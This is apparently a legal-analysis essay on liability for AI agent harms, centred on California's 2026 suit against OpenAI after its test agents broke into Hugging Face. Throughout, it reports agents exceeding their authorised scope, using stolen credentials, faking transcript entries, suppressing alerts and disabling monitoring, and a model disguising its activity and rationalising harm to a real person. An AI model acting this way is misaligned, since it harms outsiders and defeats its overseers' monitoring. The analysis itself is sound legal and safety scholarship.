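California is now testing a civil version of the theory. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction and blames OpenAI's decision to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous. The complaint names only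 the two organizations as defendants, whereas Florida's June suit over harm to consumers also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and generally does not require proof of intent. He alleges that OpenAI ran unsafe tests, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares, typically by polluting a river or blocking a road. Here the shared interest would be in computer systems that are safe from OpenAI's experiments. The nuisance claim looks less certain, because a court would have to decide whether a series of separate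 break-ins interferes with a public right or only with each victim's rights.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If true, this weakens OpenAI's description of the breach as a rare confluence of events. But "lost control" could cover anything from a blocked attempt to open a web page to an attack on a stranger, and OpenAI has not published details of most of the incidents.

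Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices. He also seeks restitution and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at only $1,250 a violation, because it counted so many misleading communications. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore cost it far more than the claim that it lost control of its agents, though the court-ordered changes might matter more than the penalties from either claim.

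OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he pointed to the company's technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing such behavior. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general, but Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Bonta also writes that OpenAI itself claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, the company's monitoring raised the alert and its staff then contacted Hugging Face.

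The reply about other labs is weaker than it sounds. American courts have long held that an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), barges sank in a storm, and the owner of two tugs lost the case because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them. And if every major lab had recognized the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that no one could have foreseen it. The reply does help OpenAI against a claim about its particular culture, because a danger common to every lab may have more to do with the technology than with one company's pursuit of growth. Four campaign groups accept the point about other labs but treat it as a reason to sue several of them. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they use the same statute against Anthropic,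 Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is at an early stage, and by early December no court had ruled on any of Bonta's allegations. He repeated in a newsletter on November 22 that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Hindsight and vague standards

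Any safety procedure looks inadequate after it has failed. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter said yes. Among others, who were told that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, more than half said it should have taken the precaution. Jurors who know that agents attacked Hugging Face will likewise find it hard to read the warning of June 27 as the on-call staff read it. Judging a company's "culture" makes this problem worse, because the term is so vague that a jury could find a bad culture behind almost any accident.

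*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's summary conceded that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while the full report says "could". The commentary treats the difference as important, and it matters legally because "should" comes close to admitting fault, while "could" only describes what was possible. Both versions begin with the words "with the benefit of hindsight".

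The best answer is to set the standard before any harm occurs. A jury can then ask whether the company met it, which depends much less on how things turned out. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Suppose these standards require a company to stop testing whenever an agent escapes its sandbox, until a named executive has reviewed the cause. A court could then determine whether the company had followed that rule without discussing its culture.

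The accord is voluntary and came after the summer's incidents, so it cannot decide either of them. The standards may also prove weak. But courts often treat an industry's own commitments as evidence of what is reasonable, and they can treat a company's internal rules the same way. Bonta's claim that OpenAI broke its own policies may therefore be stronger than his claim about its priorities, if he can show which policies it broke and when.

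### Compliance on paper

Fixed standards encourage companies to satisfy the wording and change nothing else. Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that there was little evidence that internal compliance programs reduced misconduct, and that companies often adopted them to reduce liability. AI companies have the same temptation. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments for its models, including assessments of the danger of losing control. Publishing these is much easier than containing a model, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had not published them for its latest releases, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

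Juries seem able to recognize a policy that exists only on paper. Skansen Interiors, an English refurbishment firm, was the first company to defend its anti-bribery procedures before a jury under an older failure-to-prevent offense. Its managing director had paid bribes to win contracts. Skansen argued that its general commitment to honesty, some contract clauses and its payment controls were enough for a business of about 30 people, but the jury convicted it in 2018.

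The practical reply is to look at what happened when a control was needed. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on June 27, so the useful evidence is what staff were supposed to do with the alert and whether they had the authority to do it. With AI agents, an auditor also has to check that the control still works when an agent acts against it. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who only confirmed that the monitoring software was installed would have missed this.

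### Liability and the incentive not to look

The law and economics scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman pointed out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that liability can discourage a company from investigating itself. Internal investigations help a company prevent wrongdoing, but they also create evidence and make the authorities more likely to discover any wrongdoing. If the second effect is larger, the company has a reason not to investigate.

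Suppose the pharmacy chain faces a $10 million fine for a serious dosing failure. Without reviewing its chatbot's logs, it has a 10% chance of such a failure each year, and the authorities would discover 30% of failures. Its expected annual fine is 10% × 30% × $10 million, or $300,000. With reviews, the chance of a failure falls to 6%, but the authorities would discover 80% of failures because of the reviewers' records. The expected annual fine rises to $480,000. The reviews make children safer but leave the chain $180,000 a year worse off, before it pays the reviewers.

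Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on what the company does about misconduct. It pays in full if it failed to monitor, investigate or report, and less if it did all three. If the fine drops to $4 million for a chain that reviews its logs and reports what it finds, the chain's expected fine is $192,000, and reviewing becomes cheaper than not reviewing. Organizational fault can create some of this incentive by itself, because a court can blame a company for failing to look. But the company has to trust that courts and prosecutors will reduce the penalty if it investigates and reports. A new chief executive at Skansen had investigated the bribes and reported them to the police, and prosecutors charged the company anyway. The judge gave it an absolute discharge, which meant no penalty, partly because it no longer had any business or assets.

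OpenAI's technical report gave the public, and Bonta, a list of warnings with dates, which could lead other developers to write shorter reports. But the threat of liability also brought out information that OpenAI had not volunteered, since the figure of more than 80 incidents emerged only through a state investigation. OpenAI's report discloses that some of its outside experts worked for its lawyers, an arrangement that in American cases can keep an investigator's notes from the other side.

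METR faced the same incentive as the investigator. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they were aware their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. This concern affected their judgment calls when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand full transcripts and let them return twice to fill gaps. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information.

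For organizational fault, the more important limit was the investigation's scope. Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problem, or the earlier incidents in training. The outside review therefore explains in detail why hundreds of agents joined the attack, but does not examine why the team that saw an agent on the internet in May failed to get it stopped. A regulator with the power to set the scope could investigate that failure, but staff might answer more guardedly than they did with METR, because a regulator could fine their employer and METR could not.

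## Treating the AI system as the company's employee or as part of its mind

Proving organizational fault usually requires using records the company controls to work out how it operated. American law often makes this proof unnecessary. Under respondeat superior, a company is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even if it was well run.

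The US Supreme Court applied this rule to crimes in New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States (1909). The railroad's assistant traffic manager had broken federal law by giving sugar shippers secret rebates on the published freight rate. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court upheld fines of $108,000, reasoning that without corporate liability "many offenses might go unpunished" (quoted by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis in *The Body Corporate*, 2020).

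The rule makes a company liable only for the wrongs of its employees. If a pharmacist on the pharmacy chain's telephone line carelessly tells the father to give his daughter 20 milliliters of syrup, the chain is liable for her mistake. If the chain replaces her with a chatbot that gives the same answer, no employee has advised him, and his lawyers must look instead for someone who chose or tested the chatbot carelessly. If the wrong requires knowledge or intention, they may find nobody who had either. As Diamantis writes on the Oxford Law Blogs, algorithms that teach themselves can do harm "even if all the humans involved are entirely innocent".

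He also worries that this rewards companies for automating too early. Suppose the telephone line costs $1 million a year in wages, and its mistakes cause $200,000 of harm, which the chain pays for. A chatbot would cost $900,000 and cause $400,000 of harm. Counting the harm, the telephone line is cheaper, at $1.2 million against $1.3 million. But if the chatbot's victims cannot prove that any employee was careless, the chain pays only $900,000 and saves $300,000 by switching. In practice some victims would win, so the saving would be smaller, but the chain would still have an incentive to choose the option that costs more overall.

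### Knowledge on a server

Diamantis's first repair draws on a 1998 thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, much as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always carries it, uses it routinely and trusts what he finds there.

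*The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) applies the idea of an extended mind to companies. It proposes that courts sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems. If an algorithm fills a role that employees would otherwise fill, the company should be treated as having whatever mental state a court would infer from the same pattern of behavior by employees. For example, if a bank's traders kept buying shares the day before the bank's clients announced takeovers, a court would probably infer that they were using inside information. Under Diamantis's proposal, the court would infer the same if an algorithm with access to the clients' files had made the trades.

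The theory bears on a question that aggregation left open: whether OpenAI knew about the stranger's credential that an agent used in May, which appeared only in its logs. If everything on a server counts as part of the company's mind, OpenAI knew. The comparison with Otto suggests otherwise, because he consults his notebook all the time, and a log that nobody opens is more like a diary he has forgotten. The claim that OpenAI knew would be more reasonable if the company had relied on software to read those logs and act on them.

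Without a limit like this, ordinary mistakes would become fraud. Air Canada's systems held the correct refund policy and presumably also the chatbot's answer to Moffatt, so the airline would have "known" it was misleading him. Diamantis's focus on patterns helps avoid this result. A single wrong answer from a chatbot should not suggest that the airline meant to deceive anyone, just as one from a human clerk would not. Thousands of identical, uncorrected errors in the airline's favor might suggest an intent to deceive.

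### Control and benefit

The second repair draws on employment law as a whole. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) argues that the reasons companies answer for their employees apply equally to the algorithms they run. Companies control the work, benefit from it, and are best placed to correct whoever does it badly. In *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022), a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's harm as if a human employee had caused it. The algorithm would gain no rights or legal status.

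The control condition causes a problem when an AI agent escapes. If a court looked only at the moment of harm, OpenAI could say that it no longer controlled agents that had broken out of their sandbox, and a company's defense would be stronger the worse its containment had failed. Employment law avoids this result by asking whether the employer had the right to control the work. According to the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, employers keep that right "however infrequently exercised". OpenAI had the right to stop its test at any time, and it used that right on July 20.

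### Two proposals from 2026

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intention in law has never been only a matter of what someone was thinking. An American court once held a man to the sale of his farm, although he said he had signed as a joke, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. They say a court should ask whether treating an AI system's behavior as intentional serves the purpose of the particular rule. It could therefore be treated as intentional in a contract dispute but not in a prosecution. In either case, the legal consequences fall on the people and companies behind the system.

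One proposal lists five factors: how far the system chose its own methods, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design led people to rely on it, how hard its behavior is to explain, and how risky the setting was. Two experiments support the first two factors. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server while researchers introduced missing files, blocked permissions and other failures. Across 50 trials, it often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents held 100 negotiations over a software license and regularly invented budget limits that were not in their instructions.

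The server experiment does not show that the agent "meant" any wrong it committed, because it was persisting with a task someone had assigned it. The negotiations are better evidence of intent, because the agents added the lies themselves. A company that sends such agents to bargain for it can hardly call their lies unforeseeable. Gervais and Nay would generally hold the company to what its agents say. They would define an agent's job by its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, so an agent told to "negotiate the best available terms" would have a much broader job than one told to "offer the list price".

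They are more cautious about criminal liability. They would ask whether the people who deployed the system were reckless, rather than transfer a guilty mind from the machine to the company. A company that deliberately avoided testing how its system behaved under stress might count as willfully blind.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use the AI system as evidence about the people behind it. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction, because a court looks through the system to human choices. The goal the system was built to pursue is evidence of what its makers intended, its predictions are evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. A graph maps how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, so that a court can trace the harm back through those influences.

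In the running example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy copyrighted material on a huge scale. The user's request was lawful, and nobody chose the copying. A court would examine what the system's training had rewarded. A reward for getting around copyright protections would be direct evidence of intent, while a broad goal that foreseeably led to harm might show only recklessness or negligence.

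They assess safeguards with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's own safety filter estimates that one dosing answer in 5,000 is dangerous. If the chatbot gives 20,000 dosing answers a year, the chain should expect four dangerous ones. If each causes $30,000 of harm on average, the expected loss is $120,000. A review that would catch them costs $50,000, so skipping it would be careless. The chain also could not claim that the danger was unforeseeable, because its own software had estimated it.

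The method is weaker where it counts knowledge "embedded" in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every kind of harm, so the method would treat its developer as foreseeing almost any of them. Risk estimates that a system actually produced are much better evidence. AISI's later simulations, in which most models often attacked despite acknowledging the harm, show what Anthropic and AISI could have learned by asking earlier, but they don't show that either organization knew it.

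| Proposal | What the court attributes to the company | Main test | Must a human be at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamantis, extended mind | Stored information as knowledge, automated decisions as intention | The software fills an employee's role, and the pattern of conduct would reveal the mental state in employees | No |
| Diamantis, employed algorithms | The algorithm's conduct, as if an employee's | Substantial control and substantial benefits | No |
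| Gervais and Nay | Conduct treated as intentional for a particular legal purpose | Five factors, weighed differently in each area of law | For crimes, yes; otherwise it depends on the claim |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Human fault, inferred from the system's features | Goals, predictions and safeguards | Yes, where the claim requires fault |

### Mobley v. Workday

In a pending American case, the plaintiff uses agency law in the opposite direction, to try to hold the software's supplier liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform to screen applicants. They all turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Federal laws against discrimination at work cover "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued Workday was one.

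*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024. She let Mobley proceed with claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. Mobley argued that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's software, which was "participating in the decisionmaking process". The legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that Lin saw no meaningful distinction here between human and software decision-makers. Such a distinction would let employers hand discriminatory screening to software and let the software's makers escape liability. Chang would still exclude a vendor whose database stores applications without scoring them.

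The alleged legal agent is Workday, not its software. But Lin treated what the software allegedly did as Workday's own conduct, which is the step Diamantis wants courts to take. The ruling does not test the harder part of his theory, because it involved disparate impact, which requires no mental state. The ruling also depends on the words "any agent" in particular statutes, so it would not automatically help the father in the pharmacy case.

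A legal agent must be subject to the other party's control, yet employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang again relies on the right of control, since employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract. A client has similar power over a lawyer, even though the client cannot direct the lawyer's professional judgment.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to rejected applicants aged 40 or over. More than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked her to reverse that decision and to refuse class actions that could cover millions of applicants. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and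 hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has not yet ruled on whether Workday discriminated or whether it was in fact the employers' agent.

### Who employs a borrowed model?

Companies lent workers to one another long before they lent AI models. In Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith, a 1946 English case, a harbor authority hired out a crane and its driver to a cargo-handling firm, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The House of Lords held the harbor authority liable because the firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane.

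A deployer likewise tells a model what to do, but the developer's training largely determines how the model does it. The developer therefore looks more like the employer when a model handles a sensible task dangerously, and the deployer does when the task or setting was the problem. The analogy works best for a developer that runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model as the harbor authority could recall its driver. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download has given up most of that control.

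In the Mythos 5 test, AISI wrote the instructions, allowed internet access and could stop the runs, and the findings were useful to it, so it meets both of Diamantis's conditions. Anthropic had shaped the model's conduct and also stood to benefit from an independent test. It is less clear whether Anthropic had enough control, which depends partly on how far it could monitor or stop a model that an outside tester was using. English courts have accepted since 2005 that two employers can both be vicariously liable for the same worker, so a court need not always choose one.

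### Is an attack part of the job?

An employer is not liable for everything an employee does. In 1834 an English judge said that a master is not liable for a servant who is "going on a frolic of his own", and American law similarly excludes acts by which the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. But an act can still be part of the job even if the employer forbade it. In United States v. Hilton Hotels (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though the agent's manager had twice told him not to do this.

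OpenAI's agents resemble the purchasing agent more than the servant on a frolic. Their job was to find and exploit security flaws, and they did this to the wrong computers to do better on the test. OpenAI's best reply is that it did not benefit. The railroad's rebates brought in business, but stolen answers were worthless to a company that wanted to measure what its models could do. An employee who cheats on the employer's own exam is arguably acting against the employer.

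Diamantis's test is based on the benefit from the algorithm as a whole, and OpenAI clearly benefited from its research model. The answer is less clear under the traditional rule, though the agents were still pursuing the goal they had been given. It would be odd if a company could set a goal, reward success and then disown the methods as outside the job. The same reasoning applies to Mythos 5, which attacked a stranger's software project to solve the challenge AISI had set.

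The other two incidents are easier. Cruise's taxi did a driver's work, and a human driver who pulled away with a woman under the car would almost certainly have been careless. Cruise would therefore be liable for the taxi's conduct as it would be for the driver's. Employees wrote the false report, so ordinary respondeat superior applies to it. Air Canada's chatbot did the work of a customer service clerk, so the employee model would make the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong answer. The tribunal reached the same result by finding the airline itself careless.

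### Can a machine do wrong?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for AI systems because a machine cannot commit a legal wrong. Diamantis would change the law so that a court asks whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong.

This works fairly well for negligence, because courts already compare a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. But suppose the pharmacy chain's human advisers give a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers, and its chatbot once in 5,000. Each dangerous answer looks careless when a court examines it alone, so the chain is liable for the chatbot's errors even though the switch made children safer. That seems acceptable for damages, since the chain now pays for a fifth as many injuries, but it is a poor reason to blame the chain for switching.

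Wrongs that require a mental state are harder. Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after a developer warned that its code was dangerous. If a person did this, it would be strong evidence of guilty knowledge, and Gervais and Nay's factors would support treating the edit as intentional for some purposes. But Gervais and Nay would not base a criminal conviction on it, because they think punishment requires someone who can be blamed.

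### The careful employer

Hilton's conviction also shows that precautions count for little under the rule. The hotel had a policy against the threats and had repeated it to the man who made them. Liability this broad is common in civil cases, but it is much harder to defend when the state is punishing the company. American prosecutors and sentencing judges can give credit for a good compliance program, but the company is still guilty. The rule could be harsher for companies that use AI, because one model may do the work of thousands of employees and repeat the same mistake in every conversation.

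In *The Body Corporate*, Diamantis offers a way to narrow the rule. Courts use a single test to decide both what a company did and what it was thinking, and he would separate the two. He agrees with critics that current law attributes employees' mental states to companies too readily, but he thinks it attributes too few acts to them, because it overlooks harm that comes from a company's systems. A court that followed him could treat the break-in at Hugging Face as OpenAI's act, even though no employee carried it out. It would decide separately whether OpenAI was at fault, using evidence such as the June 27 alert and the decision to resume testing on July 7.

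## Holding the AI system itself responsible

All the theories so far assign fault to a person or a company, even when a court finds that fault by examining what the AI system did. Some philosophers and lawyers think the system itself could be at fault. That would matter most where every human was careful, as with the household robot that injures an infant.

### From companies to machines

Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that an AI system could itself be responsible for what it does. A company is not human, but List thinks it can be responsible for its actions because it can hold beliefs and goals of its own and act on them. An AI system can also pursue a goal by acting on information about its surroundings. If a company can be responsible without being human, it is hard to see why a machine could not be.

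List argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it has moral agency, knowledge and control. Moral agency is the ability to judge whether a choice is right or wrong and to respond to that judgment. Knowledge means having, or having access to, the information needed to assess the options. Control is the ability to choose between them. List does not require consciousness, which he thinks bears on whether a machine's own welfare matters.

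List was tentative about how far machines could meet these conditions. He wanted regulators to allow autonomous systems into high-stakes settings only if their makers had built them to function as moral agents or someone had agreed in advance to accept liability.

Cruise's taxi clearly cannot be held responsible, because its software had no means of judging an action wrong. Air Canada's chatbot probably cannot be either. The answer is less clear for the AI agents of 2026.

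### What the agents wrote before they acted

OpenAI's agents made something like moral judgments. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' written reasoning and found no case where an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Agents often wrote that it was not. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems.

A few agents acted on such thoughts. One concluded that the others were doing something malicious and did not take part. Another went on using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the other agents about emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

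Restraint like this was rare. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent alerted a human, and at most six considered doing so. The finding that agents recognized the attack as out of scope comes from AI-run scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so we can't tell from it how many of the attackers did.

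The Mythos 5 test is more informative about List's knowledge condition. In August AISI was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", Axios reported. Later replays by Järviniemi and colleagues help answer that. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of its earlier steps, and the researchers edited that summary just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked after about four had been added, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run with all 16.

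The agents also seem to have had control over their actions. At least one of OpenAI's agents refused to join in much the same position as hundreds that attacked, so nothing forced them to take part. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only nine of its 43 runs in July. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

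So Mythos 5 usually stopped when ordered to, but not when it had evidence that it was about to harm someone. An employee who steals anything he hasn't been expressly forbidden to take controls his actions, but he doesn't seem to understand why stealing is wrong. Mythos 5 had the information and a good deal of control, but it fell short on moral agency because its judgments, when it made them, did so little to guide its actions.

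### Is this knowledge?

In the replays, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 in one run and let it continue the task in another, starting both from the same summary. The model therefore called the attack harmful in a run where it attacked nobody, so the replays do not prove that it knew it was attacking a real person when it did so. They do show that it could draw the right conclusion when asked. For a person, that would be good evidence that he ought to have known, which is enough for negligence but not for an offense that requires knowledge.

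The reasoning in the attacking runs is more direct but mixed evidence. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs included any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. In one run, Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was active in the discussion it planned to tamper with, then decided the setting was "presumably staged". Its reasons for such conclusions were often poor. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer must be an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model carry on.

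English law could be surprisingly lenient toward a person who reasoned like this. If an offense requires knowledge, an honest belief to the contrary is normally a defense, even when it is unreasonable. The prosecution would answer that he was willfully blind, but it would have to show that he had deliberately talked himself out of his suspicion. Recklessness would be easier to prove, at least in the runs where he noticed the risk. Anthropic uses "recklessness" in a different sense from the legal one, to mean its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task.

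OpenAI's agents have less of an excuse. The agent that wrote about the user's authorization came close to stating the knowledge required for the offense of unauthorized access, and it did so while working, not in answer to an investigator. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior, and a door lock can display "unauthorized" without knowing anything. Unlike the lock, however, some agents changed their plans after writing such things.

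In some runs, that is probably enough to count as knowledge in List's sense, but fault requires more. The law blames people who know what they are doing partly because that knowledge gave them a reason to stop. That reason apparently had very little influence on most of these agents, which may be better evidence of how OpenAI trained them than of any guilt.

### Nobody inside the machine

In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue against extending responsibility from companies to AI systems. Companies consist of people and act through them, but AI systems do not. Many arguments for blaming a company depend on those people. For example, if a court punishes a company, its shareholders have a reason to put better checks on its managers. Punishing an AI system puts no such pressure on its parts.

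They illustrate the difference with a loan-approval program built by a racist programmer. The program keeps turning down the same applicants even if he later gives up his racist beliefs, whereas if everyone in a racist company gives up theirs, they will also start removing its racist policies. This is rather generous to companies, whose bad routines often continue after the people who set them up have changed their minds or left. Still, somebody at the company can notice the routine and object to it.

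Bhargava and Velasquez also reject Pettit and List's earlier argument that blaming the company makes up a shortfall when no individual is to blame. They reply that a bad outcome does not create a fixed amount of blame that somebody must receive. That seems right, and it removes one tempting reason for blaming machines, which is that nobody else is available to blame.

None of this refutes List's 2021 argument, which requires machines to meet the same conditions as companies, not to be made of the same things. Bhargava and Velasquez leave open whether an AI system could be responsible. They think the case may be easier to make directly, because a company's actions can be blamed on its members, and an AI system has no members. But the difference they identify makes List's moral condition harder for machines to meet, because a company can rely on its staff's judgment, while an AI system has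 to make the judgment itself.

### Crimes without a guilty human

Crimes in which no human has the required mental state create practical pressure to blame machines. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, expects such crimes to spread into the physical world because AI agents can hire people through online job platforms. In February 2026, an agent used RentAHuman, a site that exists for this purpose, to find someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

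Suppose a user asks an agent to recover money that a former business partner owes him, and lets the agent decide how. The agent pays a courier to collect a laptop from the partner's office, falsely telling her that a client left it there. She believes this, so she is not guilty of theft. The user asked for something lawful. English law can convict a person who commits a crime through someone innocent, but here the agent, rather than the user, deceived the courier.

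The agent cannot be an accomplice either, because the law does not treat it as a person or accept that it has a mind. Krook's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika companion chatbot that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise". Police later caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged him in the same way would probably have been guilty too. Chail himself was still plainly guilty, whereas in the laptop case there may be no criminal at all.

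Even so, Krook finds holding AI agents responsible unsatisfying and impractical. He would extend the liability of users, developers and the people whom agents hire.

### What punishment could achieve

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examined in detail whether to punish AI systems in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They think there is a coherent case for it. The law already punishes companies and convicts people of some offenses without proof of a mental state. Convicting an AI could publicly condemn the harm on the victim's behalf, and might satisfy the many people who, in surveys, blame the AI itself. They nevertheless conclude that punishment is not justified, because it would require radical changes to the law and could be costly, and because modestly extending people's criminal and civil liability would work better.

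Abbott and Sarch thought that punishing an AI system might deter the people who make and use it. OpenAI's agents provide some evidence on whether the system itself can be deterred. Because they believed the scorer would check how they got each answer, they held answers back, but they also worked on concealment. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data clearly wanted to tamper with their own transcripts, and that about 7% of transcripts contained faked entries.

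Being shut down deterred them even less. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One message told a volunteer to go ahead if it would accept "permadeath". Threatening such an agent with deletion would be pointless. A developer could perhaps train a model to fear deletion, but a model that works hard to avoid deletion is not obviously safer.

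As far as anyone knows, punishing an AI system doesn't hurt it, whereas when courts punish a company, at least its shareholders feel it. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine infecting a self-driving car with a virus after it kills someone, and compare this to shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. They accept that future systems might be able to suffer.

In practice, developers respond by retraining a model, restricting it or withdrawing it. OpenAI stopped work on the main model in the breach, and it plans changes to training, more monitoring of reasoning and tighter security for its other models. These measures serve some of the purposes of prison, since they stop the model from acting and are meant to reform it. They don't require a verdict against the model, but they also don't compensate Hugging Face.

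It is hard to check whether reforming an AI system has worked. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not say how much of the improvement was genuine.

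The developer bears most of the cost of these measures, through lost work and lost sales. A court that ordered a company to delete a model would in effect fine the company whatever the model was worth. A careless developer with an obsolete model would lose almost nothing, while a careful one with a new model might lose billions of dollars. An ordinary fine can take account of how the company behaved.

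### Legal personality

The law can treat something as a person without deciding that it deserves blame. A company can own property and be sued because statute allows it, whether or not it has beliefs. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission's 2025 paper described legal personality for some AI systems as a "perhaps radical" option. The commission was not sure that any existing system was advanced enough, but it expected the option to come up more often as the technology improved.

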